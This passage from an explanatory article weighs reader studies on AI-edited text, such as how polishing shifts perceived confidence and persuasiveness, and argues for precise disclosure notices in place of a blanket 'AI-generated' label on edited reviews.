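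Ratings still shifted when a person had written more of the text, but by less. The average shift was 10.2 points when the chatbot worked from bullet points, which KDP would call AI-generated text. Assistance had about half that effect, with average shifts of 6.0 points when the chatbot improved a full paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one.

Further experiments with 8,798 readers found that the more the AI changed how writers came across, the more readers trusted those writers and the more persuasive they found the AI's text. The study covered only political opinions, but the finding matters for product reviews too. If a chatbot makes a hesitant customer sound confident and knowledgeable, shoppers may give her opinion more weight than if she had written the review herself.

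This is a reason not to assume that polishing is harmless, but it does not mean that polished text should carry the usual label. Altay and Gilardi's participants took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had done everything. On a real customer's edited review, that label would suggest that a machine had invented her experience, a more serious error than overestimating her education.

Readers' preferences do not settle which uses of AI need a label. Participants in the same study agreed most strongly with labelling articles written entirely by AI (5.8 on a seven-point scale), but they also favoured labels for most other uses, including editing. Almost everyone in Prajod and colleagues' study accepted AI for rephrasing and structuring news. But Raj, Berg and Seamans found that readers penalised fiction written with AI's help, and one of Nakano and colleagues' participants questioned the sincerity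 of an apology letter after learning that 10% of it came from AI.

The evidence supports exempting spelling and grammar corrections from a general "AI-generated" label, mainly because the label would misinform readers. The case for exemption is weaker when a chatbot improves a whole paragraph, since this can change how confident and expert the writer seems. A more exact notice, such as "The reviewer wrote this text and used AI to edit it", would tell readers about the help without suggesting that the reviewer's experience was invented. Altay and Gilardi found that the label did not lower perceived accuracy when readers understood it in roughly that way.
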